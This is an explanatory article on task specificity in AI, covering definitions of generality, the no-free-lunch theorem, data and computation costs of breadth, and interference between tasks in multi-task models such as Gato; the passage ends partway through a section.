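# Task specificity and performance: why narrow AI agents reach superhuman skill first, and when they do not

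## What narrow, general and superhuman mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many tasks they can do and in how well they do each one, and the two need not go together. Stockfish, a free chess program, beats every human player but can do nothing else. A frontier language model, one of the strongest current programs for reading and writing text, can translate a contract, find a bug in a program and explain the rules of chess, but it plays chess below the strength of a human master. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) reports that a model trained for chess reached a rating of 2697 on the scale used by the website Lichess, more than 450 points above Google's Gemini and more than 600 above OpenAI's Sol.

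In both Go and the prediction of protein shapes, a system built for that one task passed the best people while general systems were still far behind. Explaining why narrow systems lead in some tasks but not others requires some machine learning and careful use of the words "narrow", "general" and "superhuman".

### Networks, training and agents

Most of these systems contain a neural network, a mathematical function built from many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The adjustable numbers are called the network's parameters, and their values store what the network has learned.

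Training means changing a network's parameters to improve its outputs. For example, suppose a network has one parameter, *w*, and turns an input *x* into *w* times *x*. The training example has the input 2 and the right answer 6. With *w* = 1 the output is 2, and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient is the slope of the error with respect to each parameter. Here it is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, which is negative, so raising *w* lowers the error. Training moves each parameter a small step against its gradient. A step of 0.05 times the gradient raises *w* to 1.8 and cuts the error to 5.76. More steps bring *w* close to 3, where the error is zero. Large networks are trained the same way, with billions of parameters changing at once.

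Unlike that procedure, reinforcement learning doesn't need right answers to compare with. The system acts and receives a numerical reward from its environment, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. A Go program can learn from a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, without anyone marking its individual moves.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning.

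*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of "agent", and even OpenAI and Anthropic define the word differently. For comparing machines with people, it is enough to define an agent as a system that chooses actions in sequence and is judged by their results. A Go program and a language model that books a flight both qualify. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its chemical sequence, is one of the best examples of a specialist, but it is hardly an agent because it gives one answer and stops.

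### A narrow system can come from a general method

A narrow system, or specialist, is designed or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. A general system, or generalist, is a single system trained to do many different kinds of tasks. Both definitions describe the finished system, and the method used to build it may be much broader. AlphaZero, a method from Google's DeepMind laboratory, works for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but each network trained with it plays only one of them. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns*, made the same observation about programs that learn Atari video games by reinforcement learning. The technique is general-purpose, but the program has to learn again from scratch if the game changes slightly.

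A network designed for language can reach grandmaster level at chess after narrow training. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) trained Llama, a type of network that Meta developed for language, on chess. Its estimated rating was 2630, which would put it above roughly 90% of human grandmasters, though the estimate comes from games against versions of Stockfish, not against grandmasters. The broadly trained models at the start of this section fall short of master level. This contrast suggests that the breadth of training matters as well as the network's design, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because the models also differ in size and in how they choose a move.

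Stockfish is narrow in both senses, since its programmers wrote much of it specifically for chess. The distinction matters for explaining why specialists lead. When a narrow *method* wins, part of the reason is the knowledge of the task that people built into it. That explanation is weaker when a general method wins after narrow *training*, and practice on a single task is then the more likely cause.

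### How to grade breadth

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known scheme. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The scheme classifies systems by both performance, meaning their level of skill, and generality, meaning the range of tasks on which they reach a given level.

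| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | calculator software | people doing piecework online |
| 1. Emerging | an unskilled person's level, or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none |
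| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than all humans | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold | none |

The placements are approximate, and the judgement on language models dates from September 2023. General systems have improved since then. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which compares models with a well-educated adult across ten areas of human cognition, scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with a "jagged" profile of strong and weak areas.

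Part of the pattern in the table follows from the definitions. A narrow system reaches the bottom row by beating everybody at one task, whereas a general system has to beat everybody at most cognitive tasks. These definitions almost guarantee that narrow systems get there first, so a fair comparison has to hold the task fixed and look at which kind of system first passed the best humans at it. Morris and colleagues leave room for this, since they allow a general system to reach higher levels on a subset of tasks than its overall grade.

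Two columns are also rather few. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree. Above a null level for systems that can do no task at all, their scale has five steps:

- **G.1:** one specific task, with no transfer even to close relatives. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, sits here.
- **G.2:** a family of related tasks with a common structure. Waymo's self-driving car is their example, because driving bundles several tasks together.
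- **G.3:** several domains that call on different abilities, as with ChatGPT-3.5.
- **G.4:** the majority of human cognitive domains.
- **G.5:** all of them.

On this scale a single AlphaZero network belongs at G.1, while the AlphaZero method looks more like G.2.

Both schemes depend on somebody deciding where one task ends and the next begins, and Morris and colleagues decline to specify either the list of tasks or the share of them that a general system must pass. Hernández-Orallo shows that the variance of a system's scores across tasks is a misleading measure of generality, although low variance might seem to indicate a general system. An agent with scores of 6, 6, 4 and 6 has a higher variance than one with 3, 3, 2 and 3, even though the pattern is the same at twice the scale. The problem is worse when every task is pass or fail, because the average score then determines the variance,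 so measuring the variance adds no information.

A better measure starts from difficulty. Give every task a difficulty *h*, and let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks of that difficulty that an agent solves. Its capability is the area under this curve:

$$\Psi = \int \psi(h)\,dh$$

Its spread records how far the successes stray from the ideal pattern, in which the agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond:

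$$S = \sqrt{2\int h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}$$

Generality is then 1/*S*. A weak agent can still be perfectly general if it does all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones.

Suppose a test has equal numbers of number puzzles and word puzzles at every difficulty from 0 to 10. Agent A solves every puzzle up to difficulty 5 and none above it. Agent B, which is narrow like the chess program, solves every number puzzle and no word puzzles. Both agents solve half the test and have a capability of 5. For A, the integral under the root is 12.5, so the spread is √(25 − 25) = 0 and generality has no upper limit. For B, the integral is 25, so the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and generality is 0.2.

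The measure can give a specialist and an unreliable generalist the same score. An agent that gets a random half of the puzzles of each kind right, at every difficulty, has exactly B's curve and therefore B's generality. Every score also depends on the difficulty scale, and what is hard for people may be easy for a machine.

### What a claim of superhuman performance has to state

An agent's performance is superhuman if it measurably exceeds that of the best humans on a stated task under stated conditions. Morris and colleagues set the bar at outperforming 100% of humans. Whether performance counts as superhuman depends heavily on the conditions, which are easy to leave out.

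The percentiles in the grid refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing compares an AI only with people fluent in English. An AI can outperform the average member of such a group and still fall far short of its best member. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the levels scheme, says that existing tests lack robust comparisons with human performance. The comparison also depends on the tools people have. Morris and colleagues argue that a self-driving car should be compared with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, because that is the realistic alternative.

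A claim of superhuman performance should also state the time limit and the hardware. A chess program plays better with a minute per move on a large computer than with a tenth of a second on a phone, and people also play worse when rushed. A result in blitz chess, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game, does not carry over to a tournament game lasting hours.

Whether a program counts as superhuman also depends on whether it is judged by its average or its worst performance. A program that wins 99 games in 100 and loses the last through a blunder that a beginner would notice is superhuman on average. That is enough for a match, but perhaps not for driving a vehicle. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses the stricter standard and grades an agent, under fixed resources, by its lowest result over the sets of tests in each family of abilities. Most claims of superhuman skill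 are about average performance.

In games the usual yardstick of average performance is the Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If the gap is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, then

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{\,\text{gap}/400}}$$

A player should score about 0.24 per game against an opponent rated 200 points higher, who should score about 0.76. At a gap of 400 points, the expected scores are 0.09 and 0.91. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives the strongest programs, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, ratings of 3652 and 3444 on an April 2026 list of chess engines. With a gap of 208 points, Stockfish should score about 0.77 per game against Leela.

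The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction. A rating therefore has meaning only within the pool of players whose games produced it. The top chess rating in *Game Arena* (2026), 1325, comes from games among ten language models and cannot be compared with a club player's 1325. Stockfish's 3652 similarly comes from games between programs. Subtracting a world champion's tournament rating from it would not give a precise forecast, although Stockfish would undoubtedly win.

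### The claim under test

The claim that specialists lead has two parts. The first is that a system built or trained for a given task surpasses the best humans at it before any general system does. The second is that the structure of the task determines when this happens. This structure includes whether a program can reproduce the task's rules without error, so that practice in the program is equivalent to practice on the real task, and whether an automatic test that takes little time or compute can distinguish success from failure.

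The part of the claim about narrowness and the part about task structure could each hold without the other. Specialists might always surpass people first, even if the order in which machines did so across tasks depended only on money and fashion. Or task structure might determine when machines surpass people, with specialists and generalists doing so at about the same time. If a broadly trained model passed the best people at a task before any specialist did, that would be evidence against the part about narrowness. The part about structure would be weakened if people stayed ahead of machines for decades at a game with exact rules and a clear winner, or if machines surpassed people early at a vague, hard-to-score task.

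## What a system gains from assumptions that fit one task

A chess engine contains assumptions that fit chess but are useless for most other tasks: two players alternate, the board has 64 squares, and a bishop never changes the colour it stands on. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder et al., 2026), co-written by Yann LeCun, argues that a system becomes good at a task only through assumptions that fit it, and that AI developers should therefore aim for superhuman specialists and give up on generality.

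One argument for specialization starts from the no-free-lunch theorem, summarised as the claim that no single method works best on every problem. Another starts from finite resources. A system with a fixed amount of energy can use it on a few tasks or spread it over many, and as the number of tasks goes to infinity, the energy left for each goes to zero. Two further arguments are that tasks can compete inside one model, and that an organism with traits for many environments rarely has the ideal set for any of them.

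Finally, they argue that specialization can make planning faster. A planning program typically describes the world as a list of facts, each true or false, and looks for a sequence of actions that makes the goal true. Fifty such facts allow 2<sup>50</sup> states of the world, about a quadrillion, and in the worst case every known method needs time that grows exponentially with the number of facts. A specialist handles only some environments, goals and actions, and can avoid the worst case by exploiting their regularities.

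The arguments from resources and planning both prove less than they seem to. Nobody trains a system on infinitely many tasks, and a real generalist does not have to divide its training between tasks. Ten tasks with nothing in common would each get a tenth of the training, but if they have most of their content in common, each loses little when the system trains on all ten. Goldfeder and colleagues concede that shared structure helps. The planning results describe the hardest problems in a very broad class. A generalist that has to plan a delivery route faces only that route, and it does worse than the specialist only if it fails to use the method that makes routes easy.

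### General does not mean universal

The paper continues a public argument from December 2025. LeCun had said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence is specialized. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

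A universal intelligence would act well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis makes the much weaker claim that a general intelligence has an architecture that can learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)". His model is the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program, and he regards human brains and large AI models as approximations to it. He also grants that any finite system has to specialize to some degree around the tasks it is learning.

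Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can play far better.

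Much of this dispute is about the meaning of a word. Both sides accept that a finite system needs some fit to its tasks, and neither estimates how much performance such a system loses by staying broad. Hassabis assumes enough time, memory and data, which leaves that question open.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing general intelligence with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a concept that is also broader than their title suggests. SAI is the ability to adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and to adapt to useful tasks they cannot do at all. An ideal SAI system would be a broad learner that quickly becomes a specialist. *A New Framework for Machine Intelligence* (Torres Montoya, 2018) had drawn a similar contrast, measuring intelligence by adaptability and specialization by performance. Goldfeder and colleagues measure SAI by how fast an agent acquires new skills,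 but that speed needs a unit, because a learner that needs few examples may still need a lot of computing time or many attempts in the real world.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

The theorem comes from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, and it is about search. Let $X$ be a finite set of candidate solutions and $Y$ a finite set of possible costs. A problem is any function $f$ from $X$ to $Y$, so there are $|Y|^{|X|}$ problems. An algorithm $a$ looks at the candidates it has tried so far, together with their costs, and picks one that it has not tried. After $m$ different candidates it has seen a sequence of $m$ costs, $d_m^y$. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$, and for every such sequence,

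$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where the sum runs over all possible problems. Any score that depends only on the costs seen therefore has the same average for every algorithm, including random guessing. Running time plays no part in the theorem, and neither do repeat visits to the same candidate.

In a small example, three boxes stand in a row, and each either holds a prize or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher may open two boxes and succeeds if it finds at least one prize. One searcher opens the left and middle boxes. A second searcher assumes that those two boxes always have the same contents, so opening both would waste a try. It opens the left and right boxes instead.

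| Arrangements | Left and middle | Left and right |
|---|---|---|
| The 4 in which left and middle match | 2 successes | 3 successes |
| The 4 in which they differ | 4 successes | 3 successes |
| All 8 | 6 successes | 6 successes |

An algorithm gains as much performance from an assumption on problems where it is true as it loses on problems where it is false. Wolpert and Macready describe performance as the alignment between an algorithm and the distribution of problems, meaning that an algorithm does well if it gets its good results on the problems that are likely to come up.

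The no free lunch theorem supports the claim that good performance needs assumptions, but not the further claim that specialists win. It applies equally to narrow and general algorithms, so even a chess engine, averaged over all possible problems, does no better than random guessing. Concluding that specialists win requires assuming that the tasks people care about are scattered among all possible problems and have nothing in common. Wolpert and Macready themselves say that no practitioner faces such a flat distribution, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption absurd for real situations.

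Experiments can partly show how far real tasks are from the flat distribution. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. Fewer than one in a thousand random strings of bits has a program even 11 bits shorter than the string itself, but real data sets compress far more than that. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues also took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained a small convolutional network on the images. Such a network looks for local patterns in pictures. These images had none, but the network still learned to predict the labels well, and they attribute nearly all of its success to a preference for simple rules. GPT-3, an early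 large language model, showed a similar preference on number sequences. The probability it gave a sequence fell exponentially with the complexity of the formula that generated it.

So one learner can do many unrelated jobs, because real jobs tend to have simple structure and neural networks favour it. But a claim of superhuman performance is about the best learner, and the experiment with the tables doesn't show that a network designed for images is the best one for predicting airline delays.

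Wolpert and Macready also anticipated part of the objection. They argue that the existence of structure alone gives no reason to prefer one algorithm to another, because someone has to know what the structure is and choose an algorithm that reflects it. They also prove versions of the theorem for some uneven distributions, such as when each candidate's objective value is drawn independently from the same distribution. Goldblum and colleagues answer this empirically, by pointing to the structure that real data happen to have.

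Another form of the result does not rely on averages. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) states that every learner fails on some learnable task that another learner succeeds at. This rules out a universal learner, but it does not establish whether the failures occur on tasks that anyone would want done.

A system still needs assumptions that fit its task, but they may not have to fit only that task. A broad system could instead allow for many possibilities and learn from experience which one is right. How much more it needs to do this depends on whether we measure examples, computation or actions.

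### Data: a long list of hypotheses needs few extra examples

Suppose a system has to learn a rule that separates winning chess positions from losing ones. It starts with a list $H$ of candidate rules, or hypotheses. A specialist's list is shorter than a generalist's because its designers have removed the rules that make no sense in chess. We also assume that the list contains the right rule, and that the training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the test examples.

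A bad hypothesis, one that errs on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, gets a single example right with probability below $1-\varepsilon$. It survives $m$ examples with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The list contains at most $|H|$ bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them survives is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep that chance below $\delta$, it is enough to have

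$$m = \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples. Take an error of 1% ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) and a 5% risk of failure ($\delta = 0.05$). A list of 2<sup>20</sup> hypotheses, about a million, needs some 1,700 examples. A list of 2<sup>200</sup> needs about 14,200. The second list is longer by a factor with 55 digits, yet it needs only a little over eight times as much data, because the number of hypotheses enters through its logarithm.

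If no hypothesis on the list is exactly right, more examples are needed. The bound that Goldblum and colleagues use for that case has $2\varepsilon^2$ in place of $\varepsilon$, so the two lists need about 84,000 and 708,000 examples, and the ratio between them stays the same. Goldblum and colleagues apply the bound to a developer who tries 100 million models on 20,000 test examples and keeps the best. With a probability above 99%, that model's score on those examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its true accuracy.

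A system can also have a long list of hypotheses without treating them all as equally likely. If it assigns the right hypothesis a prior probability $P(h)$, then $\ln(1/P(h))$ replaces $\ln|H|$. A generalist that considers simple rules more likely therefore needs little extra data to include strange ones, provided the right rule is simple. Goldblum and colleagues tested a version of this by combining a small image network, which does well with little data, with a large one that does well with a lot, and adding a penalty for relying on the large one. The combination worked well with both small and large amounts of data.

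Extra examples can still be impossible to get. A developer can download another 12,500 labelled photographs, but enrolling 12,500 more patients in a drug trial is much harder.

### Prediction: a small loss and a large computing bill

A system that predicts a sequence step by step, such as each day's weather or the next word in a text, can average the forecasts of many predictors instead of settling on one hypothesis. This average, called a Bayesian mixture, gives more weight to the predictors that have done well so far.

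The usual way to score such forecasts is in bits. A predictor that gave probability $p$ to what actually happened loses $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of ½ and 2 bits for ¼. Suppose the mixture starts with 2<sup>20</sup> predictors of equal weight. The probability it assigns to a whole sequence $x$ is the average of theirs, and this average cannot be smaller than the best predictor's share of it:

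$$P_{\text{mix}}(x) \ge 2^{-20}\,P_{\text{best}}(x)$$

Taking logarithms shows that the mixture loses at most 20 bits more than the best predictor over the whole sequence, however long it is. For ten years of daily weather forecasts, that is at most about 0.005 bits a day. A specialist whose designers knew from the start which of the million predictors was best would have almost no advantage in accuracy.

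The mixture needs far more computation than the specialist because it has to run all 1,048,576 predictors at every step. If each predictor takes a millisecond, the specialist answers in a millisecond and the mixture, on the same machine, takes about 17 minutes. With 2<sup>200</sup> predictors, no machine could finish a single forecast. The data bound leaves out the same difficulty, because it covers the number of examples but not the time needed to check every hypothesis against them.

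The limit of this idea is Solomonoff induction, which mixes all computable predictors and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It has strong guarantees, but no computer can carry it out exactly. Similarly, Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, finds that proposals for fully general agents are usually either impossible to compute or far too slow. Practical neural networks train one set of parameters instead of running every alternative, which avoids the extra computation but loses the 20-bit guarantee.

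Computing time matters most when a task has a time limit. In a chess game with a fixed time per move, a program that considers possibilities unrelated to chess has less time to examine moves.

### Action: one try at a time

Missing knowledge can matter much more when a system has to act. For example, an agent may have to open a lock that has a code of 20 binary digits and gives no feedback except opening or staying shut. Without the code, the agent has 2<sup>20</sup> possibilities to try and will need about 524,000 tries on average. If its builder put the code in, it needs one. At ten seconds a try, lacking the code delays the agent by about two months on average, whereas lacking the same 20 bits made almost no difference to the mixture.

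A faster computer doesn't help, because the agent lacks information rather than computation, and it learns very little from each failed try at the lock. The first failure rules out one code in a million, which is about a millionth of a bit. A predictor learning the same code would watch somebody enter it, and each digit would halve the remaining possibilities. A try at the lock tests only one code, whereas an observation tests every hypothesis that makes a prediction about it.

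The costs grow very differently as the range of possibilities gets wider:

| What the system pays in | Effect of doubling the number of possibilities |
|---|---|
| Examples, at 1% error | about 69 more |
| Prediction loss | at most 1 more bit in total |
| Computation, if it runs every predictor | twice as much |
| Tries at the lock | twice as many |

A general system can therefore get the extra data it needs without much trouble when examples are easy to find, and it loses little predictive accuracy. But it needs far more computation if it actually works through all the alternatives, and it is at a large disadvantage when it has to act and the only feedback is yes or no.

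The lock is an extreme case. If it reported how many digits were right before the first wrong one, the agent would need at most 21 tries, since every failure would reveal at least one more digit. Prior knowledge also helps. An agent that knows people often choose birthdays as codes will try those first, and one that can read might find the code in a manual. A problem that seems to be about action then becomes one of prediction from text, where breadth is much less of a disadvantage.

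Most tasks give an agent more information than the lock does, but they also add difficulties. The bound on examples assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, whereas an agent's choices change what it sees next. Majeed points out that an agent in the real world cannot return to every situation as often as it likes. A chess program can lose a million games and start again, but nobody can try experimental drugs on large numbers of cancer patients just to see what happens. Majeed suggests that a reasonably accurate model of how drugs act on the body could rule out many of the dangerous candidates before any trial began.

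## How tasks compete inside one model

The disadvantages of breadth described so far come from having more possibilities to consider. Goldfeder and colleagues mention a separate one, competition between tasks, which can arise even when data are plentiful. A generalist stores everything it learns in one set of parameters, so a change that improves its translation can make its chess worse. Researchers call this interference, or negative transfer.

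### Gradients that conflict

Suppose a network with only two parameters, $a$ and $b$, trains on chess and translation at once. Each task has a loss, which measures the network's errors on that task. The gradient of the chess loss is $g_1 = (1, 0)$, so raising $a$ makes the chess worse and changing $b$ has no effect. The gradient of the translation loss is $g_2 = (-3, 1)$, so raising $a$ or lowering $b$ improves translation. The two tasks therefore need opposite changes to $a$, and the translation gradient for $a$ is three times as large in magnitude.

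Joint training adds the gradients and takes a small step of size $\eta$ against the sum. The chess loss then changes by about

$$-\eta\; g_1 \cdot (g_1 + g_2)$$

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The sum of the gradients is (−2, 1), and its dot product with $g_1$ is −2. With $\eta$ = 0.1, the step raises the chess loss by about 0.2. It also lowers the translation loss by 0.7, so the total falls by 0.5 even though the chess gets worse.

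Opposed gradients don't always do this much harm. If $g_2$ were (−0.5, 1), the chess loss would still fall, but half as fast as in training on chess alone. It rises only when the part of translation's gradient that opposes chess's gradient is larger than chess's gradient itself, so tasks with large gradients tend to improve at the expense of the others.

A developer can reduce translation's influence on training by multiplying its loss by a weight below 1, but in this example that hardly helps, because both tasks improve only when the weight is between 0.3 and ⅓. Above that range chess still gets worse, and below it translation gets worse.

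Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, change the directions of the gradients instead. When two gradients have a negative dot product, their method removes from each one the part that opposes the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{|g_2|^2}\, g_2 = (0.1,\ 0.3) \qquad g_2' = g_2 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{|g_1|^2}\, g_1 = (0,\ 1)$$

A step of 0.1 against the new sum, (0.1, 1.3), lowers the chess loss by 0.01 and the translation loss by 0.1, but the total falls by only 0.11 instead of 0.5. For two tasks and a small enough step, projection never raises either loss. With three or more tasks it can, because removing a conflict with one task can create a conflict with another. The method also needs a separate gradient for every task, which takes a lot of computation when there are hundreds.

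All of this describes one small training step, and later steps may undo the damage to chess. Final skill depends on whether the tasks still conflict once training has settled and their gradients add up to zero. If both gradients are zero, each task has reached a local optimum. If they are equal and opposite, neither task can improve without hurting the other. A network with too few parameters for its tasks will end up in the second situation whatever the training method.

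### Sharing a fixed number of parameters

The one-parameter network from the beginning, which needed *w* = 3 to turn 2 into 6, shows how this happens. Suppose a second task requires the output 2 for the same input, and so needs *w* = 1. The best compromise is *w* = 2, which gives an output of 4 and a squared error of 4 on both tasks. Projection can't help, because no value of *w* suits both.

Adding one parameter solves the problem if the input also shows which task it belongs to. If the network uses *w* for one task and *w* + *v* for the other, then *w* = 3 and *v* = −2 get both right. Large generalist models need the same kind of signal. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained one network, Gato, on 604 tasks, including Atari games, conversation and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Some of those tasks give the network similar inputs, so they began a quarter of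 the training sequences with an excerpt from the same task.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this limit. It splits a language model's best achievable loss into a part that no model could avoid and an excess that comes from treating different situations as the same. Suppose two situations are equally likely, and each is always followed by a different word. A model that distinguishes them has zero loss, while one that merges them can do no better than give each word a probability of ½, for a loss of 1 bit. The excess is zero only if the model separates every pair of situations that its training data distinguish. If no setting of the parameters can do that, some excess is unavoidable. Adding tasks to the training mixture can increase the number of distinctions required but never reduce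 it.

Dalla Riva also considers a learner that incurs a penalty for every distinction it keeps, and shows that it should keep a distinction only if the average gain in prediction exceeds the penalty. Suppose a distinction is worth 1 bit in chess and nothing elsewhere, and the penalty is 0.05 bits. A specialist trained only on chess gains the full bit and keeps the distinction. A generalist trained on 100 equally common tasks, including chess, gains an average of 0.01 bits and drops it. Dalla Riva doesn't claim that ordinary training minimises exactly this combination of prediction error and penalty, but the calculation shows how a generalist could lose the fine points of a task while keeping the basics.

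A small share of the training can still have a large effect. In one of Dalla Riva's experiments, very small language models trained on program code, some of it with brackets and the rest with the brackets removed. He then measured how much better the models predicted correctly bracketed code than code with the brackets shuffled. The difference was −0.002 with no brackets in training, 0.46 with brackets in a tenth of the code, and 0.78 with brackets everywhere. A tenth of the exposure therefore produced more than half of the effect. However, the rest of the training was on the same code without brackets, so this was an easy case for tasks sharing a model.

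Multilingual models gave early evidence of a capacity limit at a larger scale. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau and colleagues (2020) held a model's size fixed and raised the number of languages from 7 to 100. Average accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 71.8% to 67.7%. Adding languages helped at first, particularly for languages with little text of their own, but after about 15 languages, competition for capacity outweighed the benefit. Widening the network fully recovered the loss with 30 languages but not with 100, partly because all the languages also had to share a vocabulary of fixed size.

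### Separate experts for different inputs

A mixture-of-experts model gives tasks some parameters of their own without adding much computation per answer. Part of the network handles every input. The rest consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a fixed number of them for each input. For example, a model might have 2 billion shared parameters and 64 experts of 1 billion each, with two experts active at a time. It would store 66 billion parameters but use only 4 billion for each word.

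In the chess and translation example, suppose the router sends each task to an expert with its own copy of *a* and *b*. A step of 0.1 now lowers the chess loss by 0.1 and the translation loss by 1.0, because each task's gradient changes only that task's copy. The model stores four parameters instead of two and still uses two at a time.

The remedy is partial because the tasks still share the router and the common layers, where their gradients can conflict. As Dalla Riva points out, the router receives only the input and no task label, and it may send chess and translation to the same expert. If it favours a few experts, the others hardly train, so developers usually add a term to the loss that rewards even use. That term can push an input away from the expert that would handle it best. Experts that share nothing also can't learn from each other's data. The most obvious drawback is memory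 use, since the next word may need any of the experts and all 66 billion parameters have to be ready, which is a bigger problem on a robot than in a data centre.

A router that picks between whole models has the same problem of choosing, and adding specialists helps little if it can't tell which one to ask. In *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026) gathered 23 language models and trained a simple router on about 15,500 science and mathematics questions. A perfect router would have gained from every model added to the pool, but as the pool grew, the trained router did worse relative to the best single model in it. The router beat that model only when the pool came from one family of models or when its members got different questions right.

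### What direct comparisons found

In the best-known comparison, Reed and colleagues trained a second network with the same design and size as Gato (1.18 billion parameters) on nothing but 51 Atari games. It beat the average human on 44 of them, while Gato did so on 23. Both networks learned by imitating recordings of other programs, each trained on a single game. On the seven games where the Atari-only network fell short, those programs had also scored below the average human, so the network did about as well as its data allowed.

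None of these results is superhuman in the sense used here, because the bar was the average player. Atari recordings of these games made up 9.5% of Gato's training and all of the specialist's, so the comparison doesn't separate interference between tasks from the effect of less practice. Lack of exposure is probably not the whole explanation, however. Gato trained for a million steps on batches of 512 sequences, each with 1,024 tokens, which are small units of text, image or action. That is about 520 billion tokens, of which about 50 billion came from these games. The recordings contain only about 1.3 billion tokens, so Gato must have gone through them roughly 40 times.

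The pattern is less uniform in other results from the same work. Gato scored 75% on the hardest level of BabyAI, a test of following written instructions in a grid world, while two earlier systems trained only on that level scored 77% and 90%. It stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes with a real robot arm about as well as a system built for that job, although stacking made up under 3% of its training.

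The number of parameters per task does not explain the differences by itself. A network of 79 million parameters, a fifteenth of Gato's size, learned all 50 tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm exercises, and succeeded 96.6% of the time. That is 1.6 million parameters per task, slightly fewer than Gato's 2 million. Atari games, which the network must play from screen images, seem to need far more.

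Reed and colleagues also withheld four tasks from training and then taught them to a 364-million-parameter version of Gato from a limited number of demonstrations. On two of them, training on everything else first gave the best results. On the Atari game *Boxing*, a network that started from random values did better than any that had trained on other tasks first. The researchers suggest that the game looks too different from the rest of the data for the earlier training to help.

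*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, tested a newer robot model on 100 simulated household chores, with ten attempts at each. One shared policy, meaning a network that turns what the robot senses into movements, completed 27.2% of the 1,000 attempts. A bank of policies trained on subsets of the chores completed 40.6%. The bank completed 80 of the chores at least once, and the shared policy completed 70.

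The 13-point gap is large, but specialization is only one of its causes. The group used earlier tests to choose a policy and its run settings for each chore, which helps even if no policy is a specialist. Suppose two broadly trained policies each succeed 30% of the time on average, one with 40% at cooking and 20% at cleaning, and the other with the reverse. Using each where it is better gives 40% on both. For one half of the chores, the group could choose from 25 saved versions. The bank also had many times as many parameters in total as the shared policy.

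The group acknowledges that specialization, choice of version and settings all contributed, and says the question needs a test with equal parameter counts and computing power. They saw a more direct sign of interference during development, when a policy trained on 12 of the chores beat the shared policy on those 12. Even so, a policy for 12 chores did best when it started from weights trained on all 100, so the narrow policies also drew on broad training.

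### Evidence that a generalist need not lose

Interference is not a mathematical necessity. Dalla Riva states that a generalist with no excess loss on a whole mixture of tasks will match or beat every specialist on its own task. The reason is simple. If task $i$ makes up a share $\alpha_i$ of the mixture and the model's excess loss on it is $\Delta_i$, then

$$\Delta_{\text{mixture}} = \sum_i \alpha_i \Delta_i$$

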